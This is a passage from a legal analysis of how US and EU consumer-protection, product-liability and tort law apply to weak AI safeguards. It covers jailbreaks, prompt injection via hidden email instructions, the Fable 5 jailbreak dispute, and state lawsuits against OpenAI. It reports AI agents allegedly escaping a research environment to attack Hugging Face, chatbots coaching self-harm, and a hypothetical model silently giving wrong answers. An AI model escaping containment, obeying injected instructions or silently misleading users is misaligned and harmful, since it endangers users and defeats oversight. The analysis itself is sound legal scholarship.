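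| "Blocks 99 percent of jailbreak attempts" | A fair test in which more than 1 percent succeed |
| "Fulfilled 38 of 100 forbidden requests in this test" | Test records with a different result |

The claim about testing may be the easiest to check, because the company either ran the test or didn't. Percentage claims need more care. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, a teenager who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). And if all successful attempts use the same public jailbreak, anyone who copies it may succeed nearly every time. The 99 percent figure could be accurate and still mislead parents who take it to mean that their own child is very unlikely to get through.

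The FTC can also object to what an advertisement implies. A picture of a child alone with the chatbot, under the words "built with safety in mind", might suggest to parents that they needn't supervise. But Sayyed notes that if the implied claim isn't reasonably clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC needs outside evidence of how consumers understand it, such as a survey. For some implied claims, the FTC must also take special care to establish that they matter to buyers.

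### Whether a system card corrects an advertisement

If the advertisement instead said "safe for teenagers" and the system card stayed the same, the company would argue that it had publicly disclosed the jailbreak. That argument would probably fail, because a correction has to be easy to notice and strong enough to overcome the impression the advertisement created, and a system card is even easier to miss than fine print. A parent who sees the advertisement on a phone has no reason to open a long technical report, or even to know that it exists.

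The answer may be different for a bank that buys the same model to answer its customers' questions. The bank's security staff may well read the system card before the bank signs a contract. If the seller gave them the card and pointed out the test result, the bank would struggle to claim that it wasn't warned.

A system card can even hurt the company. Florida's complaint against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, quotes a 2023 technical report in which the company warned that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes when given unsafe input. Florida uses that warning as evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger. The FTC can win a deception case without proving a bad motive, but knowledge can increase what a company pays under state law. A Florida court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation if the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

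This gives companies a reason not to publish honest test results, which opponents could use as evidence against them. A company that publishes nothing is harder to catch, but it still needs a reasonable basis for any factual safety claim, which partly corrects the problem. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggested that test results could provide that basis for claims developers already choose to make. They also warned that many AI benchmarks do not reliably measure what they are supposed to, so even an accurately reported score may be poor support for a safety claim.

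### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

At least ten states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, and their cases rely partly on its safety claims.

Florida filed first, on June 1, in a state court in Highlands County. It sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and several OpenAI companies. Four of its ten counts come under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and allege unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, and the collection of young children's data without their parents' consent. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

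Some of the claims Florida attacks are much more specific than others. OpenAI has called safety "core to our mission", which a judge could easily dismiss as puffery. Its public statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is closer to a factual claim, though OpenAI could point to the word "helps" in its defense.

Florida's most testable allegation is probably that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. The state alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and evaluated the model for one week when it needed months. Altman reportedly overruled, personally, safety staff who asked for more time. OpenAI may reply that "adequate" is a matter of opinion, but a court can at least find out how long the testing took and who objected.

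The Florida case has almost nothing to do with jailbreaks. The words "jailbreak", "bypass" and "circumvent" do not appear in the complaint. The closest it comes to describing a circumvented safeguard is an allegation that children under 13 can get a subscription by entering a false date of birth.

Florida also cites researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, who posed as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning and then a detailed plan for drug use, a very low-calorie diet or self-injury. The group's chief executive said there seemed to be no safeguards at all. If that is right, a real teenager would not have needed a jailbreak to get the same answers. This makes Florida's case simpler than one about jailbreaks, because OpenAI cannot blame a user for deliberately bypassing its safeguards.

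Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately on October 14 under their own consumer protection laws. Katz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety and want financial penalties and changes to its safety practices. Arkansas also wants to restrict tests of advanced AI and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI adds more safeguards.

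According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the eight states make an allegation about safety testing much like Florida's. They also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, and that OpenAI's AI agents hacked other companies. None of the allegations Fortune and Katz describe depends on a user defeating a safeguard.

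OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also said it was reviewing "misaligned models" and had found nothing comparable to a July incident in which one of its agents hacked another AI company. In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations, so the states' allegations may describe an older product.

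But in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. If OpenAI told parents that those protections worked, a lawsuit over that claim would be much closer to a case about weak safeguards than the states' suits are.

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. The suit is mainly about the July incident, in which Bonta alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents left its research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days.

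The safety claim at issue is OpenAI's alleged assurance that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The assurance is specific enough for a court to test by finding out who was watching the agents and when. But it has little to do with jailbreaks. According to Bonta, OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments, so nobody needed to get around them.

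The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Bonta as writing that the company "failed to keep its models secure". The failure in this suit was that OpenAI did not contain its own agents, although the wording suggests a case about unreasonable security. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, reported OpenAI's response that it had improved safety since the summer.

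No court appears to have ruled on the safety claims in any of these suits, and some may settle first. In August, Meta ended a trial over teenagers' social media addiction and settled claims by nearly every state for $18 billion. It also agreed to strengthen protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. A similar settlement with OpenAI could change ChatGPT's safeguards without a court deciding whether its advertising was deceptive.

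### The FTC's proposed statement on undisclosed steering

The FTC's recent work on deception by AI companies has focused on a different concern, that developers secretly bias their models. On July 1, 2026, it proposed the policy statement President Trump had ordered on "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Both commissioners voted to seek comments, which the FTC accepted until July 31. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) listed the proposal as still in consultation after that date.

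In the FTC's view, AI companies promise in their marketing, explicitly or implicitly, that an AI system will try to give the best answer it can within its technical limits. Consumers therefore don't expect a company to steer answers towards some other goal, and a company that does so without telling them is probably deceiving them. One of the FTC's examples is a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.

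Neither a good motive nor a state law that requires the steering is a defence. Honest mistakes are different because the FTC is concerned with deliberate design choices and does not treat inaccurate answers as deceptive in themselves, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. A company can also change what users expect with a clear and prominent disclosure.

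Sayyed objected that the FTC had treated different companies' slogans, many of them puffery, as a single promise made by the whole industry. He wanted evidence of what each company had claimed and how its customers understood it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF noted that the FTC had quoted xAI advertising a "truth-seeking" companion and Anthropic advertising a model trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure", which are different promises. They also argued that the statement would violate the First Amendment by having the FTC judge which answers are accurate.

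Consumer and civil rights groups objected for a different reason. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejected the idea that a company deceives consumers by removing bias from its model. Several critics added that a policy statement cannot override state laws because it is not legally binding.

The objection about slogans seems right to me under the FTC's own 1983 standard, but the proposal could still matter for safeguards. If general marketing implies a promise to pursue accuracy, then "safe, accurate, and secure" might also imply a promise that the safeguards work. An agency that reads slogans this broadly would have trouble dismissing "built with safety in mind" as puffery. A court could still call it puffery, because judges interpret Section 5 for themselves.

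### Whether hidden safeguards could be deceptive

The proposal could also get a company into legal trouble for having safeguards, because a chatbot that refuses a request stops pursuing the user's goal. In a footnote, the FTC exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect, as well as limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed thought these exceptions might be sensible policy but did not follow from the law of deception. He argued that an undisclosed safety restriction steers users away from their goal, just as answers that reflect an undisclosed view about equity do.

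The exceptions may also leave out some ordinary safeguards. A general explanation of how nerve agents affect the body is probably protected speech, so the exceptions might not cover a company that trains its chatbot to refuse to give one.

An open refusal still carries little risk, because the user can see it and look elsewhere. Silent safeguards are riskier. Suppose a model detects a dangerous chemistry question and gives a deliberately wrong answer so that the user won't try a jailbreak. A student with a legitimate reason to ask would get the same wrong answer without warning. That is close to the undisclosed steering the FTC describes, and the student might well have relied on the company's claims about accuracy.

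A company could reduce this risk by telling users that its chatbot restricts some topics and may give incomplete answers about them. The company would have to put the notice where users will see it, but could leave out how its filters work, so the notice need not help anyone defeat them. However, if the notice promises that the chatbot "will never" discuss a topic, and a user gets it to do so by pasting in a paragraph from a web forum, the company has made another false safety claim.

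## The case for specific rules instead of general consumer law

An AI company cannot look up how well its safeguards must work. The unfairness test depends on costs and injuries that a court would weigh afterwards, and a deception case depends on what the company promised. Some people therefore want legislators, regulators or standards bodies to set the requirements in advance. A rule might list the tests a model must pass before release or set a deadline for responding to a reported jailbreak.

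### Slow cases and outdated rules

Hackers first breached Wyndham in April 2008, and the company settled with the FTC in December 2015. An AI company can release several models in one year, so a case that took that long would end years after people had stopped using the chatbot at issue. The FTC also tends to act only after harm has occurred, and it lost its unfairness claim against D-Link when it sued without any known victims. Other companies then have to guess which failings in a complaint mattered most.

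A formal FTC rule would also let the agency seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly broke it, even for a first violation. But Congress has made such rules slow to write, because the FTC generally has to show that a practice is widespread and offer interested parties an informal hearing.

Defenders of general consumer law reply that it exists to cover problems that no specific statute addresses yet. Suppose a 2023 law had required every chatbot to resist 1,000 listed jailbreaks. Companies could have passed by training their models on the list, even if reworded versions still worked, and the law would probably not have covered assistants that read email. A company that passed would also have argued in court that it had done everything the law required.

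### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced an AI company to withdraw two models over a reported jailbreak. The government had published no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before it would intervene.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to approved organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to the public, with filters that sent suspicious requests to a weaker model.

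Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

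At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagree about the hours before the letter. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the administration acted reluctantly (Fortune, 2026). A senior official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that the White House had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and had used export controls only as "a last resort". Officials also told Fox Business that the jailbreak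 opened up the more advanced model's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

People close to Anthropic say the government called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. They deny that Anthropic ever refused to fix a problem. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. Anthropic did not think "a narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that no leading developer could release a new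 model under that standard.

The public evidence on how serious the jailbreak was favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, which the company's first statement had left out. But Anthropic said every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the findings. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. The government does not appear to have published an analysis supporting its more alarming account. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic refused to cooperate, because most of the people describing those calls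 are anonymous.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the letter. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a group in China had gained access to Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

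On June 26 Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique almost every time but flagged more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied Commerce.

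### Why an export control is not consumer protection

The Commerce letter restricted who could use the models, regardless of how good their safeguards were. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 with the jailbreak, while a Canadian could not have used it even to write an email.

Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. In an unfairness case, the FTC would have to prove that consumers had been hurt or were likely to be, that they couldn't have protected themselves, and that the harm outweighed the models' benefits. Commerce did not have to show any of this, so the letter is almost no guide to what Section 5 requires. The letter also provided no compensation for customers. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government to get the directive cancelled.

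The letter may not have been lawful even as an export control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for excluding all foreigners.

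Commerce had also advised companies for years that letting someone use software over the internet, without handing over the underlying technology, was not an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees the reply but never the model's parameters or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the customer sued, so a court may never settle the question.

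### Acting without a published threshold

Anthropic could not have checked in advance whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious enough to make it lose both models. A June 2 executive order had told agencies to create standard tests of AI security risks by August, but Commerce acted before the government had them. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers, at the government's request.

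Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through the review by other departments that licence applications receive. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the executive order. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler did not think more regulation meant more national security.

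The episode is an excellent example of the unpredictable enforcement that supporters of specific rules criticize. But it doesn't support their complaint that enforcement is slow. Commerce acted within three days of the models' release, while the FTC would probably have taken years to do the same thing. Commerce was that fast partly because it didn't give Anthropic a hearing.

Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and transparent process. It has an interest in how such a law turns out, of course, and Sacks has accused it of using fear to obtain regulation that suits it. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

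- how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond what other available tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack; and
- how easily someone can find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. A public jailbreak that makes a chatbot write fake bank messages might also score low, because scammers have other ways to write convincing messages, but it could still cost people their savings. A threshold designed for cyberattacks on power grids may do little to protect consumers, so legislators would first have to decide which harms they want a rule to prevent.

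### What existing rules cover

Several laws now address safeguards or the dangers that safeguards are meant to reduce. Most do not give injured people a right to sue.

| Rule | Who must comply | Start date | Can an injured person sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (sexual deepfakes and child abuse material) | Sellers and users of AI systems that make such material | December 2, 2026 | No, but national remedies remain |
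| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Sellers of "high-risk" systems, such as tools for screening job applicants | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | December 9, 2026, for newly marketed products | Yes |
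| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with extra duties if their revenue exceeds $500 million | January 1, 2026 | No, except whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | January 1, 2027 | No |

The new part of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a law on easy jailbreaks. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added it in July. A company may not sell a system that can produce sexual deepfakes or child abuse material if that result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The ban applies only where a user can get the material without significant technical modification. Pasting in a jailbreak prompt from a web forum would hardly count as significant modification, but retraining an open-weight model might.

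According to the introduction to the amendment, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Companies have to consider foreseeable ways around their safeguards and take reasonable corrective measures when someone reports one. These duties resemble the ones proponents of the unfairness argument want to find in Section 5. They cover only two kinds of material, though, and regulators still have to decide what is "reasonable" even under a rule this specific.

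Article 15 is broader but fits jailbreaks less well. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. That describes prompt injection, but a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot may not be a third party, and most general chatbots are not high-risk systems.

Rules can also be as slow as lawsuits. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 but has put off Article 15's requirement until at least December 2027, partly because the technical standards companies need were late.

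Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to test them against deliberate attacks and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers to things like public health or security. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art". The chapter also calls for safeguards sufficiently robust against jailbreaking, but it sets no maximum attack success rate. A chatbot giving a teenager a dangerous diet is probably not the kind of risk Article 55 is about, unless it happens to a great many people.

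People harmed by a breach of the AI Act can complain to a regulator, and approved consumer organisations can bring collective cases. People who want individual compensation have to rely on other laws.

### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive could be more useful to some victims of jailbreaks than anything in American consumer law. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The new version expressly covers software, including AI systems. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they consider its foreseeable uses and any cybersecurity requirements that matter for safety.

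It also keeps a manufacturer fully liable to the victim when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. If a man jailbroke a chatbot and used its instructions to poison a relative, the developer could not reduce what it owes the relative by blaming the poisoner. But the relative would first have to prove that weak safeguards made the chatbot defective and that the defect caused the poisoning. If the injured person jailbroke the chatbot, a court can reduce the compensation or refuse it.

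The directive is also limited to death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, so the teacher could not use it to recover her savings. Its introduction also states that information is not a product. A developer would argue that a recipe for poison is information, whether it appears in a book or in a chatbot's answer. The victim could reply that the defective product is the chatbot, and European courts will have to decide the question.

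### California and New York

SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or do more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't specify how well a safeguard must work, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so in practice it partly resembles a deception law for a small group of companies. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

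New York came closer to setting a standard for safeguards. The RAISE Act, as passed by its legislature in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to replace this ban with disclosure duties much like California's. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

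Ordinary fraud, a teenager's diet and stolen bank statements fall well below the thresholds in both states. Anyone harmed in one of these ways would still have to rely on general consumer law or negligence law.

### Whether rules would replace consumer claims

In Europe, the new rules mostly add to the claims people can already bring. The July amendment expressly preserves national remedies for victims of sexual deepfakes. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. A specific rule about safeguards could therefore spare a victim from having to prove the defect, which is the hardest part of the case.

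American courts often use statutes in a similar way. In many states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that type of harm. SB 53 would rarely help a scam victim under this rule, since its purpose is to prevent catastrophes. California's Unfair Competition Law also lets some private plaintiffs sue over practices that another law makes unlawful. A developer would argue that the legislature left enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general alone.

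Complying with a specific rule usually does not protect a company from every other claim. In Wyndham, the Third Circuit saw no conflict between the FTC's general power and narrower data-security laws. The AI code of practice could also influence judges outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested it might shape what people around the world expect of leading developers. An American judge could treat the code as one piece of evidence about reasonable care, but would not have to follow it.

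Congress could override state AI rules with federal law, which is called pre-emption, but as of early December 2026 it had not passed a general law doing so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court, and the same order led to the FTC's proposed statement on accuracy. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

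If Congress does act, the effect will depend on which state laws it displaces. A law that displaced only AI-specific state rules could end SB 53 without affecting Florida's deception claims against OpenAI. If it also displaced general consumer protection and negligence claims over AI, and let only a federal agency enforce the new standard, the teacher could sue only the scammer.

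## Who is injured by a jailbreak, and who is responsible

A scammer, a fifteen-year-old or a hidden instruction in an email can get a chatbot to do what its safeguards should prevent. The people harmed are in very different legal positions under both the FTC's unfairness test and negligence law.

### Three victims and the injury test

The table applies the injury test to the three invented victims from the start.

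| | Teacher defrauded by a jailbreaker | Teenager who bypasses a chatbot's protections | Woman whose assistant obeys a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the victim a consumer? | Probably, though she is not the company's customer | Yes | Yes |
| Is the injury substantial? | Yes, she lost her savings | Yes, if the diet damages the teenager's health | Yes, if a thief uses her bank statements; exposure alone is disputed |
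| Could the victim reasonably have avoided it? | Perhaps, by calling her bank | Disputed | Hardly |
| Who defeated the safeguards? | The company's customer | The victim | An outsider |

The statute protects "consumers", a term that covers more people than "customers". In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit applied it to people who had probably never heard of the company. Neovi ran a website that created and delivered cheques for users, and it did little to verify that they controlled the bank accounts they named. Fraudsters used the site to draw cheques on strangers' accounts, and Neovi froze more than 13,000 user accounts for fraud. Neovi blamed the fraudsters, but the court held that the company had also caused the losses, because they were a predictable result of how it ran the site.

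*Neovi* is probably the teacher's best precedent, though a chatbot company could argue that its own case is different. Neovi produced and delivered the bad cheques itself, and it could have asked users to prove they owned an account. A chatbot user can't prove an honest purpose in the same way. The FTC's current leadership also took a narrower view of such cases in *Rytr*.

The company might add that the teacher could have avoided her loss by calling her bank. That seems harsh if the message was convincing, since people often spot scams by their clumsy writing and a language model removes that clue.

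In the teenager's case, the dispute is over whether the teenager's choices or the parent's count. In 2016 a federal judge in Seattle held that Amazon had acted unfairly by billing parents for purchases their children made inside apps without permission. The children made the purchases, but the parents had no good reason to expect the charges. A parent who sets up a teenager's account with the protections switched on has a similar argument, because the parent has taken the precaution the company offered. That argument would be weaker if the company had clearly warned parents that teenagers could get past the protections.

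The woman's case is the easiest to fit into existing security law, because an outsider took private information from one of the company's own customers. She bought the AI assistant to read her email, and she had no practical way to check every message for hidden instructions first. These facts weaken any argument the company might make that she should not have given the assistant access to her email.

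The law on unreasonable security fits worst when an adult jailbreaks a chatbot to harm a stranger. The companies in the older cases controlled something important to the victims, such as their card numbers or the cameras in their homes. If a scammer used a jailbroken chatbot to defraud a teacher, the chatbot company would hold nothing of hers. The scammer would also have needed her contact details and somewhere to send the money, so the FTC would have to prove that the chatbot's text made a difference.

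### A weakness that nobody has exploited

Suppose a researcher shows that one hidden sentence can make an AI assistant forward its user's bank statements, but no thief is known to have tried it. The Third Circuit noted in Wyndham that a practice can be unfair before it injures anyone. But Judge Donato dismissed the D-Link claim for describing only a possible injury, so the demonstration would probably not be enough by itself.

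A court would also have to decide whether to measure the risk to each user or to all users together. If two million people use the assistant, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing money this way in a year, any one of them will very probably be fine, but it is almost certain that some will lose money, about 200 on average. The FTC's 1980 letter counts small harms to many people, which favours looking at all the users together. The agency would still have to justify the 1 in 10,000 figure, and a laboratory demonstration can't do that.

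Rare disasters are harder to fit into the statute. In LabMD, the commissioners argued that a practice could be unfair if it risked a large injury, even an unlikely one. The Eleventh Circuit put their order on hold in 2016, writing that it did not read "likely" to include "something that has a low likelihood". If other courts agree, the FTC will struggle to bring an unfairness case over a jailbreak that might, very rarely, help someone make a biological weapon.

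Evidence of real misuse would mostly come from the company's own records. Its logs might contain hidden instructions from customers' emails, or the same published jailbreak pasted in by hundreds of accounts. A bank could compare the fake messages its customers received with text in those logs. If criminals were selling a working jailbreak to one another, that would also suggest they find it useful.

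Victims often can't tell that a chatbot was involved. Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing OpenAI over their son's suicide, say they learned of ChatGPT's role only because they searched his devices after his death. A short list of known victims is therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak is harmless, but the FTC still has the burden of proof.

### Harm that has already happened

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had jailbroken its coding tool. The hackers split their attacks into small tasks that looked harmless, and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. They targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few. Anthropic had access to the logs and described real damage after a jailbreak, but the direct victims were organisations, so the FTC would have to find consumers whose information or money the hackers stole.

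Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, injured far more people. From late December 2025, users asked it to undress women in photographs, often in public replies to the women's own posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January 2026 and demanded that xAI, Grok's developer, stop producing such images.

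The women could not have avoided this harm by choosing a different chatbot. Emotional harm ordinarily doesn't count as substantial injury, but the FTC has acted on behalf of similar victims. In 2015 it used its unfairness power against Craig Brittain, who ran a "revenge porn" website, even though the women in the pictures had never been his customers. Brittain settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

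Many of the requests to Grok were as simple as asking it to put a woman in a bikini. Those users had no safeguard to defeat, so the episode is better evidence of missing safeguards than of weak ones. The lawsuits against OpenAI raise the same problem. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 pending in June 2026, but most of the best-known injuries from chatbots did not clearly require a jailbreak.

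### When a third party's crime breaks the chain

A negligence plaintiff must show that the harm probably would not have happened without the company's carelessness. This is difficult if a poisoner who got a recipe from a jailbroken model could have found the same one in a library. The carelessness must also be connected closely enough to the harm, and another person's crime can break that connection.

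Older courts often held that a careless party was not liable for harm if someone else's crime had directly caused it. In 1910 Kentucky's highest court considered a case in which a railway tank car spilled petrol in an accident and a man then struck a match, causing an explosion. The court thought the railway could be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had lit the petrol on purpose.

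Modern courts pay more attention to why the defendant's conduct was careless. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a crime does not relieve a defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime was one of the hazards that made the conduct negligent. A locksmith who fits a faulty lock can't simply blame the burglar, because people buy locks to keep burglars out. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway. The landlord knew that crime in the building was rising. The building had a doorman when the tenant moved in, but the landlord had since let security decline.

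Safeguards exist to stop misuse, so a plaintiff can argue that the jailbreaker's crime is exactly the hazard that makes weak safeguards careless. This is a good argument, but it assumes the company had a duty to protect the victim. American law doesn't generally require anyone to control what other people do. The landlord had a duty because it controlled the hallway and the tenant lived in its building, but the teacher has no such relationship with the chatbot company.

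In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, even if that person is not a patient. Although a chatbot company is not a therapist, it may have a record of a user's threat and the power to close the account.

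Companies can also cite *James v. Meow Media* (2002), in which the Sixth Circuit refused to hold makers of violent games, films and websites liable for a school shooting in Kentucky. The court reasoned that they could not reasonably have foreseen what one fourteen-year-old would do. The case only partly helps a chatbot company, because a chatbot, unlike a film, answers an individual user's questions and may keep a record of them.

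Foreseeability also matters in the Florida State University shooting case, where OpenAI denies that it could have known the gunman's plans. That denial will be harder to maintain if the records show that he described the attack in advance, but OpenAI's position is much stronger if he asked separate questions that each looked innocent.

The warnings were clearer in a San Francisco stalking case. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a woman told the court in April 2026 that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account on April 8, as soon as it learned of the situation. She sued the next day, and Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing in May. The order didn't establish that OpenAI owed her a duty. But by then the company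 knew which user might be dangerous and whom he might hurt, which it would rarely know about an ordinary jailbreaker.

Two other lawsuits may show whether courts treat outsiders differently from users. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate is suing OpenAI in state court. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court. The legal claims are much the same, but the Daily Journal explains that the state case is about the killing and the federal case is about his suicide. Adams did nothing that OpenAI could call misuse, but her estate has to show that the company is responsible for another adult's decision to kill.

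Courts can also hold more than one person responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes new crimes for users who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, and strict liability for developers over public harm. The paper is about AI agents that hire people to carry out parts of a crime, and its proposals are not existing law. But they illustrate why blaming the jailbreaker does not automatically clear the company.

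### Raine v. OpenAI

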